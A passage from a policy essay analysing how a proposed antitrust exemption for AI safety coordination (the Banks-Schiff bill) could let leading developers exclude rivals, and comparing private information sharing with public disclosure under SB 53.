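Ferguson is right that regulation and the exemption together are worse than either alone, because regulation could discourage new competitors while the exemption let existing ones compete less. But a pause would entrench the leaders only if it also held back their challengers. If it bound only the leaders, everyone else would have time to catch up.

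The Banks-Schiff bill might allow the leading developers to make agreements that keep out new competitors. The part on sharing states that it doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up a market or boycotts, but the part on slowing down has no such statement and doesn't require that companies limit only their own AI. Suppose the leading developers and the largest cloud companies agreed not to rent computing power for very large training runs to any laboratory with weak security. If the companies could prove that security was their purpose, the bill might protect the agreement even though it kept a new laboratory from training a competitive model. The Attorney General couldn't defeat the exemption just by showing that the agreement harmed competition.

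The new laboratory might not even learn why nobody would rent it the chips. The bill would require the government to withhold the notices from the public and use them only for the Attorney General's court cases, so a safety regulator couldn't use them to check whether the danger was real.

Defenders can point out that companies would bear the burden of proof, and that an agreement to raise prices would plainly fail the test of purpose. Felstead notes that because the law is now uncertain, a company sued over a joint pause could face years of litigation and damages of three times the harm, so its lawyers may advise against cooperation that a court would eventually allow. Sunny Gandhi of Encode argues that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent".

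Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected an antitrust exemption but thought government guidance would help. The Justice Department can already tell companies in advance whether it expects to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that reduced competition. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Guidance seems enough for most exchanges of information, but it wouldn't stop a private lawsuit over a joint pause.

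Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities. Companies obeying a law aren't conspiring with one another, and the public would know when a pause had to begin. The law would also take the decision away from the companies that stand to gain from it. Felstead considers such a law the least likely option in the near term.

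### Telling rivals and telling the public

Both the Banks-Schiff bill and SB 53 could make companies reveal more, but to different people:

| | Sharing under the Banks-Schiff bill | Disclosure under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | No | Yes |
| Who learns about the risk? | The companies that choose to take part | The public, and state officials for confidential reports |
| Can a newcomer learn from it? | Only if the other companies include it | Yes, from the published documents |
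| What does it do for the largest developers? | Reduces their legal risk | Exposes them to criticism and penalties |

Some information is better shared privately. If OpenAI finds a way to make models ignore their safeguards, Anthropic and Google need the details immediately, and publishing them would help attackers first. But a startup outside the group sharing this information would have to discover the weakness itself, perhaps after an attack. The leaders' models would then be safer partly because the leaders share information with each other, and customers might reasonably prefer those models.

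Sharing also can't replace public disclosure as a check on power. If the leading developers all had an interest in hiding how capable their models had become, telling one another would not inform the public. Congress could reduce both problems by opening the sharing groups to any developer that can keep the information secure, and by having a redacted version of each notice published soon after a joint pause begins.
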